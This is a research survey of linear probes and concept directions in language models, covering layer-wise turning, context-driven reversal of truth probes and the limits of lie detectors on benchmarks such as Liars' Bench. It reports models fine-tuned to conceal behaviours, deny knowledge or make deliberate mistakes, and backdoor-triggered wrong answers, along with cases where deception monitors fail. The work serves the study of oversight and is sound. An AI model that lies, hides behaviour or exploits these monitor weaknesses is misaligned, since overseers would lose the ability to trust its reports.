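Henry examined whether other concepts change direction in the same way. *Geometric Evolution Maps* covers 17 concepts, including deception, certainty and sentiment, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For almost every concept, Henry used 250 pairs of sentences and computed the difference of means at the last token in each layer. Henry also scored how well each layer separates the two classes of sentences by dividing the distance between their averages by the spread within them. This score typically rises and falls more than once with depth. Henry divided each model into regions at the low points between peaks, which gave an average of 2.21 regions across the 493 combinations of concept and model.

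The directions turned a long way within these regions. The cosine between the directions at a region's first and last layers averaged 0.285 (an angle of about 73 degrees) and was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the combinations. Directions estimated from separate halves of the data at a single layer had a cosine of 0.970, so sampling error cannot explain most of the turning. This comparison is uneven, however, because Henry measured the 0.970 at the layers where separation peaks, and directions from a region's first layer are probably noisier. Directions can also turn further in wider regions, so the average cosine depends on where the region boundaries are drawn.

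Henry interprets the turning as the period when a model assembles a concept, after which the direction settles. The evidence for settling covers only one layer past each region. The average cosine between a region's last layer and the next layer was 0.828, compared with roughly 0.70 between neighbouring layers inside a region. This average excludes the 493 regions that end at a model's final layer. A cosine of 0.828 is an angle of 34 degrees, so the direction still turns after the region, but more slowly. Henry did not measure whether it stays the same from there to the output.

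To test whether settled directions are more useful, Henry removed either the direction at each region's peak or the settled direction just after the region, then measured how much separation remained in the final layer. Removing the settled direction worked better in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%). But later removal has an advantage, because the model has fewer layers left to restore the concept. When Henry compared settled directions with directions from other layers at similar depth, removing the same number of directions in both conditions, the settled directions worked better in only 263 cases (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance. In an earlier version of this control, they had worked better in 94.5% of cases, mainly because it compared removal at several layers with removal at one.

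The gain from late removal therefore depends more on depth than on the exact layer where a direction settles. Depth made little difference for detection. In a separate comparison on six models, difference-of-means probes from the peak layer and from the settled layer classified new examples about equally well.

Henry's data for GPT-2, GPT-2-medium and Gemma-2-2b do not support any conclusion about settling. In the two GPT-2 models, removing the direction often increased the separation. In Gemma-2-2b, directions from two halves of the data agreed at only 0.760, so 250 pairs were too few. The deception results also need care. Human raters accepted only about 63% of the pairs as a contrast between deception and its absence, because many of the supposedly neutral sentences expressed the opposite of deception. The sentences were also about deception, so the study did not measure whether the models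 themselves were lying.

### Turning together and changing meaning

A concept's direction can turn between layers even if nothing about the concept changes. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed directions for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "metric space" in four models, and found cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers. As a control, which Henry's study lacks, Gangloff also computed directions for 20 "pseudo-concepts", each built from 90 randomly chosen texts, and found the same cosines. The turning was therefore a general property of the residual stream.

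Oskin's small models show how this could happen. Their concept directions turned together by about 29 degrees per layer (a cosine of 0.87). A single rotation for each step between layers, estimated from ordinary tokens without any information about the concepts, predicted the new directions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming no movement. Oskin traces the rotation to the update that each layer adds to the activation. If we approximate the update to an activation h by a matrix product Ah, the activation becomes (I + A)h. This map includes a rotation unless A is symmetric, and nothing in a transformer's design makes A symmetric, because separate matrices read from the residual stream and write to it. In the trained models, A was almost as asymmetric as a random matrix.

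If all concept directions rotate together from one layer to the next, the angles between them within each layer stay the same. Suppose that at layer 10 the honesty direction is (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (0, 1), and that by layer 20 both have rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise. Honesty is now (0, 1) and refusal is (−1, 0). The two are still perpendicular, but honesty at layer 20 has a cosine of 1 with refusal at layer 10. Comparing concept directions from different layers can therefore be misleading.

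Gangloff found that the pattern of similarities among all the concepts was nearly the same from one layer to another, with agreement of 0.98 to 0.99. A map between layers, fitted to three quarters of the concepts, also helped predict the directions of the rest. For layers four apart, the cosine between predicted and actual directions was 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 without the map. Both results may be somewhat inflated because Gangloff used the same texts at every layer, so sampling errors carried over between layers.

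Some directions turn more slowly than others. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examined directions for risk-taking in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For most of these directions, the cosine between versions of the same direction at different layers fell from about 0.5 when the layers were two apart to near chance when they were eight apart. One direction, built from answers in which the models played a character, kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart. A rotation in a space with thousands of dimensions can leave some directions almost unmoved, so this exception is compatible with a largely shared rotation.

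In Llama, by contrast, the relative lengths of the truth directions t_G and t_P change between layers 7 and 16. At first t_P is longer, and the F0 probe is inverted on negated facts. A rotation alone would have preserved both lengths, so the probe would have stayed inverted even when retrained at each layer. It became correct because the change in relative lengths made the difference between true and false affirmative statements represent something closer to truth. Repeating a transfer test at each layer can distinguish this change from a shared rotation, whereas a low cosine between layers is consistent with both.

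### What one layer can establish, and how to choose it

A study of one layer can establish that a linear probe reads a label there and how well the probe transfers to other data at that layer, but it cannot rule out a more general direction at another layer. Comparing tasks at a fixed layer also favours those that the model completes early. This may partly explain why the truth probes of Ying and colleagues failed to detect sycophantic lies. The probes were at layer 33, about 40% of the way through an 80-layer model, and the answers to the science questions in those examples may become readable only in later layers. Repeating the transfer test at every layer would show how much of the failure is due to depth.

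Choosing the layer with the best test score makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at each of 32 layers on 100 statements, and every probe performs at chance (50%). The standard deviation of each accuracy is 5 percentage points, so if the layers were independent, the best one would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. To avoid the problem, the researcher can divide the data into three parts: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer, and one for a single final test. To test transfer to a new topic or a new kind of lie, the researcher must also keep examples of it out of the first two parts. Otherwise the researcher would be choosing the layer where that particular transfer happens to succeed.

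Henry tested how much this matters by choosing the layer on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other. In eight models, the settled direction beat the peak direction in 83.6% of cases, compared with 84.3% when the same data was used for both steps. The two halves selected the same layer only 55.2% of the time, so the result depended on a broad range of layers rather than on one layer. Gangloff found even less agreement on the best layer. In a 64-layer model, the best layer was 24 for 10 random halves of the texts and 60 for the other 20, while the AUROC varied by at most 0.05 over most of the model's depth. When the curve is this flat, results for the whole range are more informative than a single "best" layer.

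Some studies choose the layer where the average activations for true and false statements are farthest apart relative to the spread within each class. Researchers can calculate this ratio from the training data alone, without test scores. But Poulis and colleagues found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen for simple facts may work poorly for arithmetic.

Comparisons between models need to use relative depth, because layer 24 is 86% of the way through a 28-layer Qwen model but 71% of the way through a 34-layer Ministral model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compares concepts by calculating the cosine within each layer and then averaging the cosines. Averaging each concept's vectors over the layers before taking a single cosine changed the results by a factor of about eight.

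## How prompts and conversations change what a direction means

Even at a fixed layer, adding a short instruction around a statement can change which direction separates true statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B statements such as "The city of Paris is in France.", both alone and between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained a separate probe on each version at every layer. For simple facts about cities, including negated and combined ones, the two probes were almost perpendicular. For arithmetic and counting, the cosine between the probes was also low in the early and middle layers, but it was higher in the last ones.

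### What an instruction changes

Probes can transfer even when their ordinary cosine is near zero, so Poulis and colleagues also took the probes trained on bare statements and tested them on the prompts with the instruction. Performance on simple and negated facts fell sharply at some layers. The loss was large for counting tasks and more moderate for arithmetic. The change of angle therefore comes with a loss of transfer, though a smaller one than near-perpendicular probes might suggest.

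Differently worded instructions gave similar directions. A probe built from prompts that asked for "TRUE or FALSE" pointed in much the same direction as one built from prompts that asked whether the statement was correct, so the probes are unlikely to be detecting only the particular answer word the model is about to produce.

The two versions also end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, and Poulis and colleagues recorded activations at the final token. To check whether the punctuation explained the result, they replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop, and the directions hardly changed. But when they removed "Answer" and kept only the question in front of the statement, the directions were closely aligned with those for bare statements. Most of the effect therefore depends on the cue to answer. The model has only processed a sentence by the end of the statement, whereas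 after "Answer" it has to output a verdict, so there is no strong reason to expect the same direction in both cases.

Adding an instruction also helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to facts. At layer 25, each of three instructions raised the average AUROC of the single-operation probe on the simple city tasks from 0.96 to 1.0. A probe trained on two operations transferred weakly without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. As a control, Poulis and colleagues put "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." before the statement, again with "Answer:" at the end. Both prefixes changed the directions somewhat, but neither improved transfer as much as the instructions did.

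This is probably because the instruction gives the model the same task for both kinds of statement. A correct sum and a correct statement about Paris call for the same verdict, so a probe can detect that verdict however the model reached it. Poulis and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and in the Gemma models the main gain was in transfer from counting to simple facts instead. If the explanation is right, the instruction makes the direction more general, but the verdict it reflects may differ from the truth when the prompt encourages false answers.

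Chat format can matter as much as an instruction. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe on plain statements and tested it on statements inside a chat message. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe performed at chance at layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. Even where the probe still ranked statements well, the chat format shifted its scores, so a threshold set on plain text would not have worked.

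### Premises before a statement

Unlike an instruction to judge a sentence, a premise can add information about whether the sentence is true, so a probe ought to respond to it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes do in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using school science questions. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, and the final sentence says that a particular answer, such as "June", is correct or incorrect.

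The probes responded to premises even when their training examples had contained none. In Llama-2-7B, a difference-of-means probe trained this way gave answers an average probability of 0.49 without premises, 0.71 after premises that supported the answer, and 0.31 after premises that contradicted it.

Irrelevant text also moved the scores. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, then divided the size of the resulting change by the size of the change from the real premises. The ratio should be zero, but for the same probe it was 0.68 for random characters and 0.79 for unrelated sentences. If a real premise moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.7, a ratio of 0.68 means random characters move it by about 0.14. Training the probe on examples with premises lowered the ratios only to 0.51 and 0.61. A change in a probe's score after new text is therefore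 weak evidence that the model has drawn an inference from that text.

The experiment also included premises that the text declared incorrect. A model could follow the text or rely on its own assessment of the premise. Schouten and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B. In the later layers, scores in the tuned version depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. Instruction tuning may therefore make a truth direction follow the claims in its context more closely, although one pair of models is not much evidence.

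In a further test, the researchers moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. The probe then assigned lower probabilities to conclusions that the premises supported, by about ten percentage points at most, and higher probabilities to conclusions that they contradicted. A premise's position along the direction therefore has some causal influence on a later statement's position. The experiment does not show that the model's answers would change too, because these probabilities came from the probe.

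### Answers that change sides

A conversation can even make a probe rank false answers above true ones on the topic under discussion. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in Gemma 3 27B, as reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. They appended each answer to each question in turn and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token, so they had activations even for the answer the model would not have chosen.

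They trained a logistic-regression probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to generic questions, and summarised its performance with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to the question q, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and the sum runs over all the questions. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual one −3, the question contributes 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3. A negative total means the probe now tends to score non-factual answers higher than factual ones. If both scores change by the same amount, the margin stays the same, so it detects reversals but can miss shifts that would make a fixed threshold misclassify answers.

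Lampinen and colleagues began with a short scripted exchange about "opposite day", in which the user asks for the opposite of every real answer and the model then gives two false replies, one of them that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin for new science questions shrank after the request and became negative after the false replies. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, showed the same pattern with more noise.

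The probe may have learned which answer suits the context, which in ordinary chats is nearly always the factual one. To guard against this, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, and labelled every answer by the real facts. A direction that represents only the model's preferred answer cannot fit both kinds of example, because the preference reverses between them. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe performed on generic questions inside the later test conversations, which should have favoured a stable result.

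They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The retrained probe still classified generic facts correctly throughout both conversations. For questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the margin became negative. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern:

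| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, the answers labeled "factual" are mostly denials that the model has experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra conversation is better evidence because its correct answers are less controversial.

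The reversals appeared as soon as factual answers became reliably readable, at about layer 24 to 26, and persisted through the later layers. The choice of layer therefore does not explain them, although it did explain the errors of the probes that misread negated facts. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, did no better. Its probes often scored at or below chance on the conversation's topic, and sometimes on generic facts too.

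### What strengthens or weakens the reversal

Lampinen and colleagues varied the kind of text to find out what causes the change. When they gave Gemma only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, the margin reversed in much the same way. The reversal can therefore happen whether or not the model wrote the replies.

Stories changed the representations of related questions much less than conversations in which the model itself made the claims. When a user asked for science fiction and the model's scripted reply was a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the representations barely changed. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, that becomes conscious caused a somewhat larger shift.

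In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin for consciousness questions began to swing with the side Gemma was arguing in its current turn. A single exchange could also partly undo a long drift. The researchers ended the chakra conversation with a request to review the earlier replies for problems and a self-critical answer. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the factual side but did not become positive. The margin for generic facts unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

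The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change on the conversation topics. The smallest model may just be worse at using a long context, so results from three sizes of one model are not enough to show that the problem grows with scale.

A change in context can also reverse the effect of steering, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee the same result in another. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". With no earlier conversation, adding the direction made Gemma more inclined to answer "yes" to chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made it more inclined to answer "no". The effect on the consciousness questions was similar before and after.

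Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few concepts and a few conversations, because each conversation needed its own set of questions. They measured the factuality direction after the answer had appeared, so they could not show that it influences which answer the model gives. The steering test does not show this either, because it used a direction from another token, and that direction may have a different function. Asking the questions may itself change the role the model is playing.

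### Belief, role-play or a mislabelled probe

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the model is playing a role and that its activations reorganise to fit the role. That would explain the reversals in the two-sided argument, and also why a replayed script works as well as a real conversation while an explicit story has little effect. Another interpretation is that the conversation changed what the model believes, in the limited sense of what it treats as true whenever the matter comes up. The two-sided argument counts against this, because a belief should not reverse with every change of speaker when the script gives the model no new evidence.

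Role-play does not always reverse a truth direction, however. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They compared false claims the person would have accepted, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether, with false claims the person would have rejected. The model identified itself as the character in every test, yet the claims the character believed moved only slightly towards "true" relative to the others. Placing the claims in the model's own messages instead of the user's did not significantly change the results. Something besides the role must therefore contribute to the reversals in Gemma, which could be the length of the conversations, their less settled topics or the way the probe was trained.

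The fault may well lie in the probe, which may never have measured factuality. Von Klinski and colleagues, whose tests on likelihood and compliance revealed flaws in several earlier probes, also had three models answer nearly 1,500 questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt could not reveal which answer was false. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC of a probe based on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Their own probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, scored 0.98 both times.

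The same recipe scored 0.90 on the harder test in Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used. Gemma can therefore play a character who denies basic facts while its activations still separate the assistant's usual answers from the character's. But the test used a short character prompt and a single question, not a conversation that drifts over many turns. The probe that reversed in the chakra conversation was also trained on instructed falsehoods, so including them in training does not always prevent a reversal. Von Klinski and colleagues found that the "Did you lie?" probe in Gemma 4 31B was almost perfect on their tests for likelihood, compliance and a character's private beliefs, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

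*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) generalizes this criticism, arguing that directions for properties such as correctness follow the model's own distribution over possible answers, and represent the concept only as far as that distribution matches it. In its experiments on new questions, shared directions could indicate how concentrated this distribution was before the answer and which answers were more probable after it. This fits the chakra result well, since Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell to zero and the wrong answer became the more probable one. It does not by itself explain why the retrained probe still classified generic facts correctly, because that probe had to work when the model's preferred answers were false. Perhaps the probe combined a signal specific to well-known facts with a signal for the preferred answer, and only the second was available for questions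 about chakras.

Researchers could test this by running von Klinski and colleagues' probe at every turn of the chakra conversation. If it kept ranking the factual answers higher, the reversal would be a fault of the earlier probe. If it also reversed, researchers could train new probes on several topics, with examples from before and after a conversation about each, and test them on a topic left out of training. If these probes repeatedly failed, that would suggest that no general linear direction for factuality persists through such conversations at that layer and token.

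To tell a changed belief from role-play, researchers would need to end the role without supplying new evidence about the topic. For example, they could ask the model to mark a stranger's exam paper that contains the same claims. If the model was only playing a role, both its answers and the margin should recover at once. A changed belief should persist and affect the model's conclusions about other subjects. Two behavioural tests used by Sturgeon and colleagues would help here. They challenge the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and they ask it a question that doesn't repeat the false claim but whose answer depends on it. The request for self-criticism in the chakra conversation partly tested whether the model was playing a role, but it also indicated that the model's earlier replies might be problematic. The result was mixed and doesn't fit either interpretation well.

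Role-play currently explains more of the evidence than a change of belief does. It is also compatible with a mislabelled probe, because a direction that represents what the current speaker would assert will reverse whenever the speaker's position does. Under either explanation, people monitoring a model face the same practical problem: a probe that works on isolated questions may classify a false claim as factual late in a conversation about that claim.

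### Changes that follow a pattern

If context moved every representation arbitrarily, a monitor would need a new probe for each conversation. There is some evidence of more order than that. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 base models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that drew attention to something specific, such as the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. For each word w and context τ, they computed the displacement

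φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀),

where r is the activation at the word and τ₀ is the neutral sentence.

Different words moved in different directions. In the four models that Hu and colleagues examined most closely, the single best axis accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in the displacements, so adding one fixed vector could not reproduce the effect of a context. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and the directions of concrete words varied less than those of abstract ones. Both correlations were modest, between about −0.2 and −0.4 at all the depths they tested. Honesty is abstract, so its direction may vary more.

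The pattern of displacements was similar enough across models to allow predictions. Suppose that in one model the displacement of "hope" has a cosine of 0.8 with that of "wish" and 0.2 with that of "belief". If "wish" moves by (1, 0) and "belief" by (0, 1) in a second model, the predicted displacement of "hope" there is

0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2).

Hu and colleagues made such predictions from the displacements of hundreds of words. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source model, their predictions for unseen words in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights or random vectors. The method still requires observing the new word in the same context in the source model, so it transfers a known change from one model to another but does not predict the effect of an unfamiliar context.

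Changes in a model's answers over a long prompt can be regular as well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers by a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the probability p that it would answer the next question in the same way. They modelled this as a sum:

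log [p / (1 − p)] = initial tendency + evidence from the examples + effect of steering.

The evidence term grows more slowly than the number of examples, and the steering term is proportional to the strength of the added vector. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. A steady change in the sum can make the change in probability look abrupt. If the sum starts at −4 and rises by 1 at each step, the probability rises from 2% to 12% in the first two steps, and to 88% in the next four.

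Free-flowing text is harder to model than a list of examples, because one sentence may matter more than the ten before it. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the happiness, fear and other emotions of a story after each sentence. The ratings still followed smooth, regular paths through a space with few dimensions, and linear probes could predict them from the activations. These results concern words, personas and emotions, not truth directions that reverse. A useful model of those reversals would have to learn from some conversations how answers move, then predict which answers will change sides in a conversation on a new topic.

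## How honesty directions perform on models' own lies

Probes for truth detect whether a statement is correct, but people who monitor a model also want to know whether it believes what it says. Al Zami and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and take the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. A question about the capital of Australia then has four possible outcomes:

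| Answer without pressure | Answer under pressure | Is the second answer true? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | No, it is an error |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | Yes |

A perfect truth probe and a perfect lie detector would give different results on the last two rows. They would give nearly the same results on datasets of simple facts, which contain few such cases because models know most of the facts. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that the definition is also broader than everyday usage, which normally requires an intention to deceive.

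### Finding out what a model believes

Researchers usually decide what a model believes by comparing its answers, because using activations would mean checking one probe against another. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and kept only questions that it answered correctly. Cooney and colleagues did something similar with trivia questions and a neutral prompt.

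This works less well for a model's beliefs about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden habits, such as inventing citations. Nobody had trained it to have these habits, but 17.5% to 20% of its answers contained confessions to them. For two newer Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%.

Fine-tuning adds another difficulty. A model trained to call the sky green may still believe the sky is blue, may have changed its belief, or may just have learned a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied.

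One way to check is to set a task that depends on the belief without asking about it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing this. They then gave the models tasks such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Their two versions used the trained gender 60% and 78% of the time on such tasks, compared with 49% for a similar model from an earlier benchmark.

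Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Verifying that a statement is a lie also requires lie detection, because researchers must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Any verified test set therefore leaves out lies that existing methods cannot detect.

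### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues released the benchmark Liars' Bench in 2025. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers, all of which the models wrote themselves. The models are Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. The table gives the AUROCs that Al Zami and colleagues report for the benchmark's standard probe on Llama for six of the datasets.

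| Dataset | What the model does when it lies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | States falsehoods about the world because the prompt encourages it | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Conceals insider trading | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.45 |
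| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it can answer | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer | 0.12 |

The remaining dataset comes from models that fine-tuning has taught to answer wrongly when a certain kind of phrase appears in the prompt.

Kretschmar and colleagues trained the standard probe on activations from layer 20 of Llama's 80 layers, using identical statements that followed either an honest or a dishonest instruction. The probe detects lies when the prompt encourages deception, as the dishonest training instructions did, but fails when the model lies without encouragement or because of fine-tuning.

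Some of the labels are uncertain. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for harm-pressure choice, that model disagreed with the key for 34% of Llama's lies and 13% of its honest answers. An error in the key makes it more likely that the answer Llama supposedly knew was a guess, though it does not by itself make a label wrong, because a lie depends on belief.

Probes invert on Mistral's denials of knowledge, much as they do on Llama's (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026, *Beyond Liars' Bench*). Five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on these denials, both a fifth and two thirds of the way through the model. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset reached about 0.95, so the activations contained usable information. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials in opposite ways. The wording of the answers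 could explain the results more simply.

### Two directions that need no labelled lies

Al Zami and colleagues tested two ways of finding a direction without examples of lies. One uses role-play, an idea from *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026). Mahadik and Skapars had models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. They took the format from research on the Assistant Axis, a direction associated with a model's default character. The role-play direction is the model's average activation when playing the deceptive characters minus its average when playing the honest ones.

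Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt this direction for the four models in Liars' Bench. They added four characters who deny knowing things they know, and six honest counterparts. Every character answered the same 30 questions about workplace situations, and another language model checked whether each answer was in character. At Llama's middle layer, the direction averaged an AUROC of 0.899 across five Liars' Bench datasets. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions averaged 0.778 at the same layer.

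However, the role-play direction may not represent dishonesty specifically. Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction from five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five blunt ones, such as a critic. None of these characters was designed to deceive, yet the sycophancy direction had an AUROC of 0.998 on the convincing game and 0.985 on insider trading, compared with 0.912 and 0.980 for the role-play direction. Much of what the role-play direction detects may therefore be an ingratiating manner that often accompanies lies. The sycophancy direction failed on denials of knowledge, though, with an AUROC of 0.167.

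For the knowledge direction, Al Zami and colleagues used 60 general questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. After every question they inserted the same denial, "I do not know the answer.", and they repeated this with a second wording. The direction is

v = μ(answerable) − μ(unanswerable),

where each μ is an average activation over the tokens of the denial. The denial is false after an answerable question and true after an unanswerable one.

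### Separating a lie from its vocabulary

A detector can appear to recognise lies when it only recognises denials of knowledge. About 90% of Llama's lies in this dataset deny knowledge, but only 7% of its honest answers do. A detector that ignored the activations and scored every denial 1 and everything else 0 would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.92. It would score a random lie above a random honest answer with probability 0.90 × 0.93 ≈ 0.84, and the two would tie about 16% of the time, with each tie counting as half.

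A detector that gives denials the lower score has an AUROC of about 0.08, and reversing its scores would give about 0.92. Vocabulary alone could therefore produce either the benchmark probe's 0.12 or a score above 0.9. This makes it less likely that the model's representation of lying is truly reversed. A probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained by the benchmark's method scored 0.11 at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40.

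The test on replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." removes this cue, because a detector that uses only the words would have an AUROC of 0.5. The random band, the middle 95% of scores from random directions, is a stricter baseline. It reached 0.733 on Llama, so an AUROC of 0.7 is poor evidence of lie detection in this test. If the 78 lies and 112 honest answers had the same distribution of activations, chance variation in the sample would reach only about 0.58. The wider band suggests that the two groups differ along many directions, probably because they follow different questions.

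| Model | Lies and honest denials | Probe trained on instructions | Role-play direction | Knowledge direction | Upper end of random band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 and 112 | 0.779 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494 and 729 | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 and 128 | 0.543 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34 and 85 | 0.481 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

(For Gemma, only the opening sentence is the same in every answer.)

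The role-play direction is within the random band on Llama and Qwen, and barely above it on Mistral and Gemma. The knowledge direction exceeds the band on three models, though only narrowly on Qwen. Gemma's 34 lies are too few for a firm conclusion.

A further check supports the result for Llama. Al Zami and colleagues removed the component of the knowledge direction that lay along the difference between denying and claiming knowledge. On all the answers, the direction's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.349, so the original score had depended on vocabulary. On the identical answers, it hardly changed, going from 0.793 to 0.792.

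The control holds the reply constant but not the question, so the two groups may still differ in topic or difficulty. A stricter test would use the same questions in both groups, for example by recording a model's denials before and after it learns the answers.

### Qwen and the cost of false alarms

The role-play direction failed on Qwen, with an average AUROC of 0.441 over its three datasets and 0.187 on denials of knowledge. Only 28% of Qwen's answers were fully in character. Al Zami and colleagues raised this share to 69% by moving the description of the role into the user's message, but the direction's average transfer only rose from 0.453 to 0.469. The choice of layer may be part of the problem. The direction stayed near chance through most of the model and reached 0.852 at a layer 71% of the way through, but the researchers found that layer only by looking at the results.

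Even on Llama, detectors that ranked answers well did not catch lies reliably. Al Zami and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. The best of six detectors for each model caught 47% of the lies on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen. If 100 of 100,000 answers were lies, the best detector on Llama would catch 47 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An operator might do worse without labelled honest answers from the same situation, which these thresholds require.

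Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a deception probe detected 96% of the lies in one role-play dataset at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73%.

### Lies on request and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues compared lies requested by a prompt with lies a model learned through fine-tuning. For requested lies, they used about 5,000 trivia answers and 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each answer followed one of 128 prompts, half of which encouraged honesty and half lying. They tested a language model that judged the transcript, including any written reasoning, and three detectors that do not depend on reading it. All four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations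 between 0.41 and 0.71.

They then trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, to conceal a behaviour such as making deliberate mistakes in English-language mathematics. The models mention the behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so 0.5 is chance.

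| Detector | Requested lies | Learned lies | AUROC on learned lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

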